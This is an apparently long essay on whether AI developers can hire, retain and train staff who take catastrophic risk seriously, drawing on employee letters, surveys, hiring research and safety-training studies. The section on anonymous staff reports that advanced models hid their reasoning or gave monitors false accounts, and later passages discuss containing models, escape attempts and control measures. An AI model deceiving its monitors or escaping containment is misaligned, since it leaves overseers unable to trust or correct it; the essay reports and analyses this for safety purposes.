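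Such a letter is compatible with the theory of staff incentives, since an employee with shares has much less to lose from a rule that slows every company than from a unilateral slowdown. Outsiders could learn whether staff would accept the larger loss only by seeing them choose caution while a rival kept going. Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August, a month after its chief scientist and chief research officer signed the letter. This was consistent with the letter, since the signatories hadn't asked OpenAI to do anything in the meantime.

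### What staff say anonymously

Employees speak more frankly when they are anonymous. In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Mills about internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had become hard or impossible to contain in tests. Some employees thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted to stop training new models. According to the sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave monitors a false account of it. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were.

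In their replies, neither company denied the account or promised to stop training. OpenAI pointed to its new safety requirements, and Anthropic said its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models as well as their release.

Two dozen people would be about 0.15% of the two companies' staff on LinkedIn, and some of the sources may not have worked at either. But if most of them worked directly with the unreleased models, they could be a large part of the small group that knows the facts. Readers can't tell which is true, or whether several sources were repeating the same rumour, but they can check some of the claims against public events. For instance, OpenAI's decision to abandon GPT-6.1 Astra shows that at least one model had seemed too unsafe to release.

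Reporters had heard similar worries before the incidents of 2026. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a study commissioned by the US government, whose co-author said the level of concern among some AI company workers was "difficult to overstate". The workers were particularly worried about how managers' incentives influenced important decisions. Researchers who spoke to Huo (2026) for *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* thought companies were too focused on racing. Worried people have more reason to talk to an interviewer, so none of these accounts shows what a typical employee thinks.

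### Surveys, pay and retention

No frontier developer appears to have published a survey of randomly chosen staff. In 2022, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of opinion on AI risk, which covered machine-learning researchers in general. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI, according to Nolan. Only about 17% of the people contacted replied.

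For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and other organisations about 50 safety practices, and 51 experts replied. Almost all agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model and let outsiders audit it. Respondents from AI companies agreed with the proposals more strongly, on average, than those from universities or civil society. But the researchers chose whom to ask, and respondents didn't have to say how much delay they would accept for each practice.

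Employees paid partly in shares can lose a lot of money if the share price falls. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. If a delay reduced the value of one year's shares by 5%, an employee with average stock pay would lose $75,000.

Retention figures, on the other hand, suggest that employees don't always choose the company that offers the most money. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire estimated that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, which was making some researchers enormous offers that year. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

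Anthropic's staff may stay because they value its caution, but they also had a financial reason to stay while its shares were rising quickly in value. Before the company went public in October 2026, Nolan reported that its valuation could approach $2 trillion. Retention after the listing should be better evidence of their motives, since employees who can sell their shares have less financial reason to stay.

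A company can also keep most of its staff and still lose much of its safety expertise. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the roughly 30 people at OpenAI who had worked on the long-term safety of AGI had left. This was one former employee's count, and some of those who left may have done so for ordinary reasons.

### Staying or leaving

Employees who stay at a careless company may still be able to do a lot of good. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a developer in a great hurry where only ten employees take misalignment seriously. They have little influence, and the company will tolerate their work only if that is easier than firing them, so their safeguards must use few resources and not get in their colleagues' way. They could collect evidence of danger to persuade others, make it harder for a model to escape, and do alignment research. Shlegeris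 thinks they could substantially reduce the risk if they were thoughtful, especially if researchers outside the company designed safeguards that a small team could install.

He pictures the ten having about 3% of the company's computing budget. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, suggested in the comments on the post that 0.3% was more realistic. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, 3% would be about $268 million over six months and 0.3% about $27 million. Shah thought useful safety work was possible on the smaller budget. His main objection was that almost anything useful disrupts other people's work. He thought one partial exception was checking records of the company's model use after the fact, since colleagues wouldn't have to wait for the results.

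Others in the discussion pointed out that a careless company might keep information from the ten, stop hiring people like them, or move its most advanced project to a small trusted group. The ten could then stay for years without affecting the decisions that worried them.

Shlegeris has talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employers were not cautious enough. He writes that most of them left because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and that few had criticised their company publicly. He usually advises people to stay at companies with very few safety staff. He doesn't apply this advice to Anthropic, where so many people already work on safety that one more makes less difference.

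One reader replied that around six people had publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. Another reader, who had left the company himself, said he did so partly because he didn't trust its leaders, and that its safety policies were not a significant factor. The number of resignations "over safety" depends on whether people like him are counted.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* contrasts Coxon, who left, with Hubinger, who shared his view of the danger but stayed. Their choices conflict less than they seem to, because they did different jobs. A company loses someone who was making its models more powerful when a capability researcher leaves the industry, but someone who was making them safer when the head of a safety team does. Either effect is small if the company can easily find a replacement.

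The benefit of leaving also depends on where people go next. Leike took his expertise to a developer he presumably considered more careful. Anthropic began when employees who worried about safety left OpenAI, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman recall in *'Gambling with our lives'*. The founders gained far more influence than they would have had as ten employees at OpenAI, but they also added a competitor to the race.

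Coxon suggested that researchers who stay could use "this moment to call for different conditions", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). The events at OpenAI in November 2023 show that staff can change a company's direction in days if nearly all of them threaten to leave. It would be harder to use the same threat to make a company more cautious. OpenAI's staff had a simple demand and an offer of jobs at Microsoft, where they could have continued their work. Staff who wanted their company to slow down would have to agree on how much, and their threat to leave would be weaker if the company expected most of them to join a faster rival.

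## Whether a company can select people who take risk seriously

If most of a developer's staff would rather join a faster rival than slow down, its leaders could try to hire people who take risk seriously. In *"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard*, Arnold expected this to be difficult. One reason is that "taking risk seriously" can mean several things, and a test for one may miss the others.

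### What to look for

A developer might want staff who believe the danger is real, work carefully, speak up about problems, or would stop their own project if it became too dangerous. People often have only some of these qualities. Coxon's colleagues at Anthropic, by his account, believed in the danger but continued their work. NASA's engineers were careful, yet they kept recommending flights with damaged O-rings. An engineer who dismisses the risk of human extinction may still test her code more thoroughly than a colleague who worries about it.

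Psychologists have measured one of these gaps in hazardous work, between following compulsory safety rules and voluntary acts such as raising concerns, helping colleagues and whistle-blowing. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined 90 studies from industries such as mining, construction and healthcare, and found a correlation of 0.46 between the two, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, a worker in the top half for following rules has a 65% chance of also being in the top half for voluntary acts, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A company that hires rule-followers will therefore get many people who rarely speak up.

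Computer security experts also value the security mindset, the habit of noticing how a system could fail or be abused. The security writer Bruce Schneier illustrated it with a toy ant farm that came with a card for ordering live ants. His friend was surprised that a company would post ants, but Schneier was more interested that it would post them to anyone whose address he wrote on the card.

Yudkowsky (2022), a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants AI developers to have a similar habit, which he calls the alignment mindset. He describes it in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he drafted in 2017. When a model does well on a test, someone with this mindset asks which assumptions the result depends on and how each could be wrong, rather than taking the result as proof that the model is safe. In the comments on the essay, Rob Bensinger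 of MIRI quotes the institute's 2017 strategy, under which developers must be able to state and check every basic assumption behind their claim that a system is aligned.

People can believe in the risk and still lack the alignment mindset. Bensinger wrote in 2022 that nearly everyone working full-time on alignment relied on assumptions MIRI thought unrealistically optimistic, for example that the first very powerful systems would be safe by default. But they might have been right and MIRI wrong. This makes it hard to hire for the mindset, because an interviewer can easily mistake disagreement with her own views for a lack of care.

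### Personality and safe behaviour

Some personality traits correlate with safer work, but mostly weakly. The table converts correlations from Christian and colleagues into the chance that a worker in the favourable half for a trait is also in the safer half for behaviour. The calculation again assumes bell curves, and a trait unrelated to safe behaviour would give 50%.

| Trait | Correlation with safe behaviour | Chance of being in the safer half |
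|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.18 | 56% |
| Low appetite for risk | 0.28 | 59% |
| Belief that one can control events | 0.35 | 61% |
| Motivation to work safely | 0.57 | 69% |

These figures slightly overstate how well a real questionnaire would do, because Christian and colleagues adjusted them to show what a perfectly accurate measure would find. Motivation looks the most promising of the four and is the closest to taking risk seriously. However, nearly all the studies of motivation asked workers to rate both their motivation and their own behaviour. Behaving safely may also make workers more motivated, and an applicant who wants the job will claim to be motivated.

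The belief that one can control events was more strongly linked to voluntary safety acts (0.43) than to following rules (0.25). This is plausible because people who think accidents are a matter of luck have little reason to raise concerns. However, the ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

Beus, Dhanani and McCord (2015), in *A meta-analysis of personality and workplace safety*, found that agreeable and conscientious people behaved more safely, and extraverted and neurotic people less safely. Agreeableness was the most important of these traits. It may be less useful at an AI company, where an agreeable person might follow every procedure but struggle to tell colleagues that their launch has to wait.

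Personality matters less than the workplace for everyday behaviour. Beus and colleagues found that safety climate, which is how seriously workers think their employer treats safety, explained most of the differences in behaviour that they could account for. Personality explained a further part. For accidents, the comparison depends on how researchers measure the climate. In the studies that Christian and colleagues combined, conscientious workers had fewer accidents (a correlation of −0.26), and so did groups with a good shared safety climate (−0.39). But the correlation with each worker's own view of the climate was only −0.14. Group correlations tend to be stronger because averaging removes much of the luck in individual accidents, so the −0.39 isn't proof that climate matters more than character.

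All this evidence comes from jobs where the danger is familiar and mostly threatens the workers themselves. A miner who ignores a rule may be hurt that afternoon, while a researcher who skips a test of a frontier model will probably see no harm. The traits that keep miners safe may therefore be less effective at making researchers careful.

### How well interviews and tests predict

Companies mostly choose staff by interview, and the type of interview makes a large difference. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers by fixed rules. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports correlations between interview scores and later job performance.

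| Method | Older estimate | Revised estimate | Chance that someone in the top half on the method is in the top half at the job (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 57% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% |

The revised estimates are lower partly because earlier researchers had adjusted the correlations upwards too much. They made the adjustment because a company that hires only its best scorers can follow up only people with similar scores, which makes the test look less accurate than it is. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom the company had not chosen by that test, so most of them needed little or no adjustment.

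Results also differ greatly between workplaces. For structured interviews, the correlation with job performance would be below 0.18 in about one workplace in ten. Interviews may be weaker still on average. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) analysed data on more than 30,000 people. According to Recruiting News Network's *Are job interviews failing us* (2024), it found that interviews explain only 9% of the differences in job performance, a correlation of 0.30.

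Integrity tests ask about honesty, rule-breaking and attitudes to theft, so they seem closer to what a careful developer wants, but psychologists disagree about how well they work. *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1993) estimated a correlation of 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of performance. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) found 0.27 in studies by test publishers and 0.12 in studies by everyone else. *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 2012) argues that this second analysis used only part of the available data. In reply, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (Van Iddekinge and colleagues, 2012) reports that only about 30% of the studies from the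 1993 analysis that Van Iddekinge's team could check met the team's standards. A company would be wise to expect something nearer the lower figures, since test publishers profit from the higher ones.

A high score for job performance also doesn't guarantee caution. These studies usually measure performance by a supervisor's rating, and a supervisor with a deadline may give a low rating to someone who keeps finding reasons to delay. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence*, stress that a selection method works best when it measures what the outcome requires. A developer that wants people who will stop a dangerous project therefore has to ask candidates about stopping projects, and then check whether the people it hires do so.

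Sackett and colleagues found that selection methods designed for a particular job mostly predict job performance better than tests of general traits. An interviewer could ask every candidate to describe a time when she delayed her own work because of a danger, how the delay hurt her and who can confirm it. The company could also ask her to imagine that a launch is one day away, give her realistic test results with a worrying pattern hidden in them, and see whether she finds it and what she does next. MIRI used a similar approach in 2022, when Bensinger advised would-be research leaders to prove themselves on one of MIRI's projects and people with new alignment ideas to publish them.

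### What two interviews can achieve

When few applicants take risk seriously, even a good interview passes many who don't. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a developer and 20% of them take risk seriously. An interview passes 80% of the serious applicants and 30% of the others. That is 160 serious applicants and 240 others, so only 40% of those who pass are serious. The table shows what happens if the company adds more interviews that are equally accurate and independent of the first.

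| Interviews | Serious applicants who pass (of 200) | Others who pass (of 800) | Serious share of those who pass | Serious applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 160 | 240 | 40% | 20% |
| Two | 128 | 72 | 64% | 36% |
| Three | 102 | 22 | 83% | 49% |

The interview in this example is better than most real ones. If seriousness is a matter of degree and the company wants the most serious fifth of applicants, a structured interview with a correlation of 0.42 that passes 40% of all applicants would pass about 64% of that fifth and 34% of the rest. Serious applicants would make up 32% of those who pass one such interview and 47% of those who pass two, but the two interviews together would reject 59% of the serious applicants.

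The second interview also has to be independent of the first, which is hard to arrange. An unserious candidate who gets through one conversation about AI risk will probably get through another. If 70% of the unserious people who passed the first interview also pass the second, along with 90% of the serious ones, the share of serious people among those who pass rises only from 40% to 46%. An interview followed by a practical exercise and a call to former colleagues should work better than three conversations, because a candidate who does well on one kind of test without being serious may not do well on the others.

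A rate of 64% is enough to make warnings likely, but not to make it likely that a whole team will accept a pause. A randomly chosen team of five has a better than 99% chance of including at least one serious member, so somebody will probably notice a danger and mention it. The chance that all five are serious, as Arnold's plan would require, is only 11%.

The share would also be lower for the rarest of these qualities. If only 5% of applicants would really stop their own project, the two interviews in the table would raise that share to 27%.

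### How staff come to resemble each other

A company can do more by changing who applies than by adding interviews. If half the applicants took risk seriously instead of a fifth, 73% of those who passed a single interview from the example would be serious. That is a higher share than two interviews achieve with the original applicants, and the company would reject far fewer of the people it wants.

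The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described this process in 1987. As Christian and colleagues summarise his account, different workplaces attract, hire and keep people with different values and personalities. A workplace's staff therefore grow more alike even if nobody plans it. Christian and colleagues give the example of thrill-seekers, who may choose risky jobs, gather in the same places and come to treat risky decisions as normal. An AI company that advertises the excitement of building the most powerful technology in history might attract thrill-seekers in the same way.

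Departures can matter as much as hiring. Suppose 40% of new recruits at a company of constant size take risk seriously. If 10% of the employees who take risk seriously and 20% of the others leave each year, the serious share will eventually settle at 57%. If those rates are reversed, it will settle at 25%. A developer that drives away its worried employees can therefore cancel out the effect of careful hiring.

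AI companies try to attract and select people who share their aims. Anthropic's application form has asked candidates why they want to work there and said that it values the answer highly. In early 2025 the company also asked applicants not to use AI assistants, because it wanted to see their own interest in the company, but it relaxed the rule a few months later. OpenAI's interview guide has listed alignment with its mission and values among the qualities it looks for, along with collaboration, communication and openness to feedback.

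However, a candidate can agree with a company's mission without being willing to hold the company back. OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to build very powerful AI and make it benefit humanity, so a candidate can sincerely support the mission because she wants to build powerful AI quickly. Neither company appears to have published evidence that its questions about mission predict how carefully people work.

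Schneider's account is one possible explanation for why Anthropic's staff were more likely than OpenAI's to sign *Pacing the Frontier*. Surveying recruits in their first week and again two years later could show whether people who are already worried choose Anthropic or staff become worried after they join.

### Faking, shortages and blind spots

Applicants who know what a company wants to hear can pretend to be concerned about risk. Psychologists have found that candidates who are good at guessing what interviewers are looking for also tend to do better in ordinary jobs, so this guessing does little harm in ordinary hiring. It does more harm when Anthropic is trying to select people who worry about risk, because applicants can guess that it wants worried people without being worried themselves. If 50% of the unserious applicants in the example could pass the first interview by faking concern,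 instead of 30%, the serious share of those who passed would drop from 40% to 29%.

Integrity tests raise a similar doubt. Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that test scores had a correlation of 0.42 with misconduct workers admitted to, but only 0.15 with misconduct in company records and 0.11 with misconduct other people reported. Some of the gap arises because employers miss a lot of misconduct, and some probably because people who are frank on the test are also frank when asked about their misconduct.

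Past sacrifices are harder to fake than opinions, and no interview answer could be as convincing as Kokotajlo's decision to risk his OpenAI shares. But few applicants have had the chance to give up that much, so a company that required such proof would reject almost everyone. Former colleagues can at least say whether a candidate reported her own mistakes and what she did when a test went badly just before a deadline.

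Strict selection also leaves fewer people to choose from. With two interviews, the developer in the example needs 500 applicants to fill 100 jobs. If only one applicant in ten is also a good enough engineer, it needs 5,000. A famous company can probably find that many for most jobs, but not for the few that require experience training frontier models. MIRI had the same trouble in alignment research, where Bensinger called people who can generate promising new ideas "empirically rare". When a commenter suggested hiring more second-rank researchers, Bensinger replied that MIRI already wanted anyone with a promising idea to get funding, and he pointed to an argument against growing the field indiscriminately.

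A developer can limit the shortage by applying its strictest tests only to the people who decide whether to continue a training run or release a model, and to the researchers whose departure would most help a rival. Arnold also advised founders to keep their companies small until they were confident of the culture and knew how to preserve it as they grew. A company of 100 needs far fewer such people than one of 5,000. That advice comes too late for the largest developers, and a new company that followed it would struggle to reach the frontier.

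Staff who share beliefs may also share blind spots. Recruiting News Network warns that too much emphasis on cultural fit can make a workforce uniform and distract interviewers from ability. At an AI company, a group that agreed about the main danger might overlook others, or accept too readily that its good intentions justify keeping up with its rivals. The paranoia Coxon described at Anthropic may be an example.

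A company can reduce this problem by selecting people for how they handle evidence, regardless of how likely they initially think disaster is. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, for example, Bensinger argued that developers should begin with AI limited to narrow tasks, because aligning a system with humanity's deeper wishes would be far harder. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, replied that aligning a system with those wishes might be easier, since nobody has a simple definition of the side effects that a limited system must avoid. Both took the danger seriously, but a company that hired only people who agreed with Bensinger would not have heard Kosoy's objection.

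The people most worried about AI may not apply, because they think nobody should be building it. If half the serious people in the example stay away, the group selected by the first interview is 25% serious instead of 40%. Those who do apply are also more likely to accept the argument that a careful company must stay at the frontier, so they may be less willing to stop than others who believe in the danger. This could explain why so many senior Anthropic employees are deeply concerned about AI but still work on it.

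Shlegeris's case for joining even a careless company might persuade some of them, especially if they could do safety research without making models more capable. A developer could attract others by publicly committing to stop under specific conditions, which would give a worried applicant some reason to expect the company to act on her warnings. Those who would never join can still work as outside evaluators if the company gives them access to its models and the power to delay a release. Such evaluators don't have to want the model to succeed, and they own no shares that would lose value if it came out late.

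## What training and culture programmes achieve

A developer that can't hire enough people who take risk seriously can try to train the staff it has. Training can target beliefs about whether a danger is real, skills such as challenging a senior colleague, or people's habits when they are busy and nobody is watching. Researchers have evaluated safety training for decades in factories, farms, hospitals and offices. Workers usually learn a lot and change their behaviour to some extent, but accidents fall only slightly, if at all.

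### Knowledge, behaviour and accidents

*How Does Training Contribute to Workplace Safety?* (Bisbey, Linhardt and colleagues, 2025) combined 157 studies from many industries. *The effects of industry risk level on safety training outcomes* (Hutchinson, Luria and colleagues, 2021) analysed 100 groups of workers. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2011) included only randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which training, and found 22.

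All three teams measured effects in standard deviations. The table converts these into the share of untrained workers that the average trained worker outperforms, assuming bell curves. A share of 50% would mean the training made no difference.

| What the researchers measured | Effect | Untrained workers outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning (Bisbey and colleagues) | 1.18 | 88% |
| Safety knowledge (Hutchinson and colleagues) | 0.87 | 81% |
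| Safe behaviour (Robson and colleagues) | 1.09 | 86% |
| Use of the training at work (Bisbey and colleagues) | 0.61 | 73% |
| Voluntary safety acts (Hutchinson and colleagues) | 0.25 | 60% |
| Overall safety results (Bisbey and colleagues) | 0.26 | 60% |
| Injuries, illnesses and symptoms (Robson and colleagues) | −0.04 | 48% |

A developer needs its staff to act safely even when no rule requires it, because no rulebook covers every way a new model could be dangerous. Hutchinson and colleagues found only a small increase in such voluntary acts after training, and even that estimate may be too high. For 59 of the 100 groups, they could only compare the same workers before and after the training, so other changes at work may account for part of the improvement.

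The large effect on behaviour in the randomised trials comes mostly from office ergonomics, such as how people arrange their screens and chairs. Office ergonomics accounts for 11 of the 13 measurements, and six of those come from a single Swedish study. Counting each study once gives a similar result, about 1.2, so the Swedish study isn't responsible for the whole effect. It also shows that behaviour can improve without any benefit to health. The trained staff reported much better working habits six months later but, if anything, more aches than their untrained colleagues.

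Accidents are also too rare for most trials to detect a change. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which about 2.9% of workers in the European Union had an accident at work in a year. At that rate, the 209 participants in the median trial in Robson's review would have about six accidents a year. Even if training halved that number, the difference could easily be due to chance. The rarity of accidents doesn't explain why symptoms such as back pain, which are much more common, also failed to improve.

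Bisbey and colleagues also found that training generally has weaker effects when it protects outsiders rather than the workers themselves. Most of the people a frontier model could harm don't work for its developer, so a developer should probably expect less from training than a mine or factory would.

### Lectures and hands-on practice

Many companies give safety training as a video or an online course. *Relative effectiveness of worker safety and health training methods* (Burke, Sarpy and colleagues, 2006) compared such methods with more engaging ones, using 95 studies with 20,991 participants. It classed lectures, pamphlets and videos as least engaging, and programmed instruction and feedback as moderately engaging. In the most engaging training, workers practised the task themselves or copied someone doing it well. All three kinds improved behaviour, but workers learned more and had fewer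 accidents, illnesses and injuries as training became more engaging. According to EHS Today's *Expert* (2006), Burke told a congressional briefing that the most engaging methods were three times as effective as the others at teaching knowledge.

Robson and colleagues questioned how much of this was due to the method. Burke's team had compared the average for hands-on courses with the averages for other courses, so if the hands-on courses mostly went to firefighters and the videos to office workers, the jobs could account for part of the difference. When Burke's team used only studies with a comparison group, the benefit to health was 0.25 standard deviations, and only for the most engaging training.

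A fairer test gives similar workers different training. Robson and colleagues found only three adequate trials of this type that measured behaviour, and in these, more engaging training improved behaviour by just 0.06 standard deviations. Each trial used a single session, which lasted less than an hour in two of them, so they can't rule out a benefit from longer practice. A trial with German nursing students suggests that repetition may matter more. Students who had seven sessions on skin care over three years ended with healthier skin than those who got only an information sheet, by 0.60 standard deviations.

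A later analysis of 113 studies found that hands-on or simulation training was considerably more effective than lectures or web courses when the hazard was severe (Burke 2011). This supports having AI researchers practise on realistic cases, for example by giving them test results with a hidden sign of deception and asking them to decide whether to continue training the model. It is less clear that such practice would prevent accidents, since few of the studies measured them well.

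Training has less effect on beliefs than on knowledge. Loosemore and Malouf found that construction workers' scores for attitudes to safety rose by only 3.78% after compulsory safety training, according to *Virtual learning environment and its relationship with worker characteristics*. A compulsory course is therefore unlikely to convince a researcher who doubts that AI is dangerous.

### Changing the workplace instead of the worker

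A company can often prevent more accidents by changing the work than by training the people who do it. Dyreborg and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of workplace safety measures and found that the most effective ones removed the hazard or separated workers from it. These measures worked best when nobody had to decide to use them, as with a fixed guard on a saw. Inspections and penalties had smaller but fairly consistent effects. Training alone was ineffective, although Dyreborg and colleagues stress that it may still be essential alongside other measures.

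An AI developer can apply this to its own research. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts depends on a person pausing the run at a bad moment. A system that paused the run automatically would need a person only to restart it. A developer can also teach its staff not to connect a test environment to the internet, or build one without a connection. The second approach might have been a more reliable safeguard for the outside company that mistakenly left internet access open during tests of Claude.

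Engineering can't replace judgement about dangers nobody has foreseen. People have to decide what an automatic safety system should detect, notice when it misses something and resist pressure to turn it off.

### Teaching crews to speak up

Airlines have trained crews to challenge their captains since a United Airlines DC-8 ran out of fuel and crashed in Portland in 1978, killing ten people. Rogers (2024) recounts in *Learning from aviation….Clinician Resource Management* that the captain had failed to accept input from his crew, and the crew had not been assertive enough. Aviation authorities responded with crew resource management, which trains crews in leadership, teamwork, managing workload and staying aware of what is going on. It teaches captains to invite doubts and junior crew to press them. Similar training could help at an AI developer, where a junior engineer may have to tell the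 head of a training run that it should stop.

Most evaluations of this training measure what people say afterwards. *Learning from safety incidents in high-reliability organizations* describes a New Zealand study in which flight attendants and pilots understood each other's roles in an emergency better after training, and a German study in which attitudes to teamwork and awareness improved. Flying has become much safer since 1978, but aircraft, navigation and regulation also improved, so the accident record doesn't show how much the training contributed.

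Hospitals have adopted the same training, and many of their evaluations have the same weakness. In studies listed in *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care*, staff said they felt more able to work as a team and more likely to raise concerns with a leader. Kemper, de Bruijne and colleagues (2011), in *Effectiveness of classroom based crew resource management training*, judged the evidence on behaviour and results in health care inconclusive because the studies had weak designs and rarely observed staff directly.

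Better evidence comes from the US Veterans Health Administration, which trained surgical teams at 74 of its hospitals before training those at 34 others. The programme included a day of training, briefings before operations and a year of follow-up. According to a 2010 study in the Journal of the American Medical Association, the annual surgical death rate fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and 7% at the others. But the trained hospitals started with a higher rate, about 17 deaths per 1,000 operations compared with 15, and both groups finished at about 14. Hospitals with unusually bad results tend to improve anyway, so the training may explain only part of the difference.

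### Five principles of reliable organisations

Arnold's standard for an AI company was the high reliability organisation. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study how organisations cope with surprises, summarised what these organisations have in common in five principles:

1. **Preoccupation with failure.** Staff treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong, even if nobody was hurt. An AI company would investigate a model's failed escape attempt almost as thoroughly as a successful one.
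2. **Reluctance to simplify.** Staff are wary of labels that make a problem look familiar. NASA classed the damage to the shuttle Columbia as a maintenance problem with the tiles, so people played down its importance.
3. **Sensitivity to operations.** Managers pay attention to what is happening now, and take what operators notice as seriously as the numbers on a report.
4. **Commitment to resilience.** The organisation keeps spare people and resources and practises for emergencies, because it expects some failures to get through.
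5. **Deference to expertise.** In a crisis, the person who knows most about the problem makes the decision, whatever her rank.

Weick and Sutcliffe drew these principles from organisations that were already reliable. Companies with bad records may follow some of them too, and no experiment has introduced the principles at some hazardous companies but not others. Arnold found few good examples beyond nuclear power plants, airports and aircraft carriers.

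Arnold notes that many of the people who run aircraft carriers' flight decks and reactors are 18-year-olds with six months of training. If so, a hazardous organisation can be reliable without hiring unusually cautious or experienced people, provided its routines and supervision are good enough.

Some of that supervision comes from outside the organisation. A reader of Arnold's post argued that companies develop strong risk management almost only when regulators force them to, and predicted that nearly every highly reliable organisation would turn out to be subject to government rules. Nuclear plants, airlines and banks fit the prediction. A frontier developer that tried to become equally reliable through culture alone would have few precedents.

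Another reader thought that companies designing computer chips or self-driving cars were a better model for AI developers, because they build new things instead of running familiar ones. Their verification teams are often larger than their design teams, and try to find as many important faults as possible before release. Self-driving car companies also start in a few areas and in good weather, then expand as test results support it. This resembles a staged release of an AI model, though a model that escapes during internal testing could cause harm before the first stage.

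High reliability also takes a lot of resources, and most organisations don't need it. Arnold doesn't think the small team that runs LessWrong has a high-reliability culture. Its members once broke the site's front page with faulty code, which he considered embarrassing but not very serious. He thought the team would have to change its culture significantly if it wanted to build AGI. A developer could similarly let its product designers work fast and reserve the strictest routines for training runs, powerful internal models and the security of the weights.

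### Eight years at Genesis Health System

*"Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment" is organizationally hard* illustrates how long such a change takes with a graph from Genesis Health System, which served five hospitals in Iowa. The hospitals' rate of serious safety events fell over about eight years, during a comprehensive programme to change management and culture.

Arnold noted that the report with the graph didn't explain what the rate measured, and he wasn't sure whether to believe similar claims from other health care organisations. He later wrote that he assumed the graph was exaggerated and confused, but he still thought it suggested a minimum for how long such a change might take.

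Hospitals usually define a serious safety event as a departure from good practice that causes a patient moderate or severe harm, or death. Staff report each case and decide whether it qualifies, so the rate can fall because care has improved, because staff report less, or because they classify events more leniently. Without similar hospitals for comparison, no one can know how much the rate would have fallen anyway.

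Other hospitals have reported faster results. Cincinnati Children's Hospital aimed to reduce its serious safety events by 80% within four years. It reported in *Pediatrics* in 2012 that they had fallen by two-thirds, from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 patient-days. It also had no comparison group, but its result suggests that eight years may not be the minimum. The Veterans hospitals measured a change in deaths within about a year, though from a narrower programme for surgical teams.

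Even four years is a long time in AI. If METR's November 2026 estimate held, time horizons would double about 13 times in four years and 27 times in eight. The trend may not last that long, but the models at the end of such a programme would still differ greatly from those at the start. In 2023, when Arnold was writing, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of AGI by 2030, seven years later, at 50%. Anthropic, founded in 2021, is less than eight years old.

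Rapid growth makes the task harder. At a company that doubles its staff every year, half the employees have been there for less than a year, so newcomers learn many of their habits from other newcomers. Arnold points out that hospitals also have an advantage, because nearly everyone who works in one wants to avoid killing patients and staff soon find out when they have harmed someone. Staff at an AI developer may disagree about whether the danger exists.

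A developer can become safer before its culture has finished changing, because it can automate a pause or give testers more authority within weeks.

### How training fades

People forget some of what they learn in training. In *Generalizability of Total Worker Health® Online Training for Young Workers*, young workers' safety knowledge rose after an online course and had partly declined by the follow-up, though it was still higher than before the course. Refresher courses are the obvious remedy for forgetting, but they do less for someone who remembers a rule and has stopped following it.

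A reader of Arnold's post gave an example from a high-containment laboratory where his wife had worked with the virus that causes COVID-19. Staff had degrees in biology or related fields, and had to complete about a month of safety training and pass an exam before they could enter. Yet they put off replacing filters and batteries when their positive-pressure suits signalled that it was time, delayed replacing ultraviolet lamps, and stayed all night without proper sleep to finish experiments. There was also a rumour that somebody had brought in a mobile phone.

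This is a second-hand anecdote about one laboratory, and part of it is rumour. The reader's explanation is plausible, though. He thought staff became overconfident because nothing bad had happened, much as NASA's engineers became used to damaged O-rings.

Experience can mislead careful people. Suppose that delaying a filter change causes an infection once in 1,000 times. Someone who delays it 100 times has a 90% chance of never seeing any harm, so the rule against delay seems unnecessary from her experience. But 50 such people in one laboratory would cause five infections on average. Their managers could correct the false impression by collecting everyone's near misses and showing them to the whole staff. This is harder for AI developers if the accident they fear has never happened anywhere.

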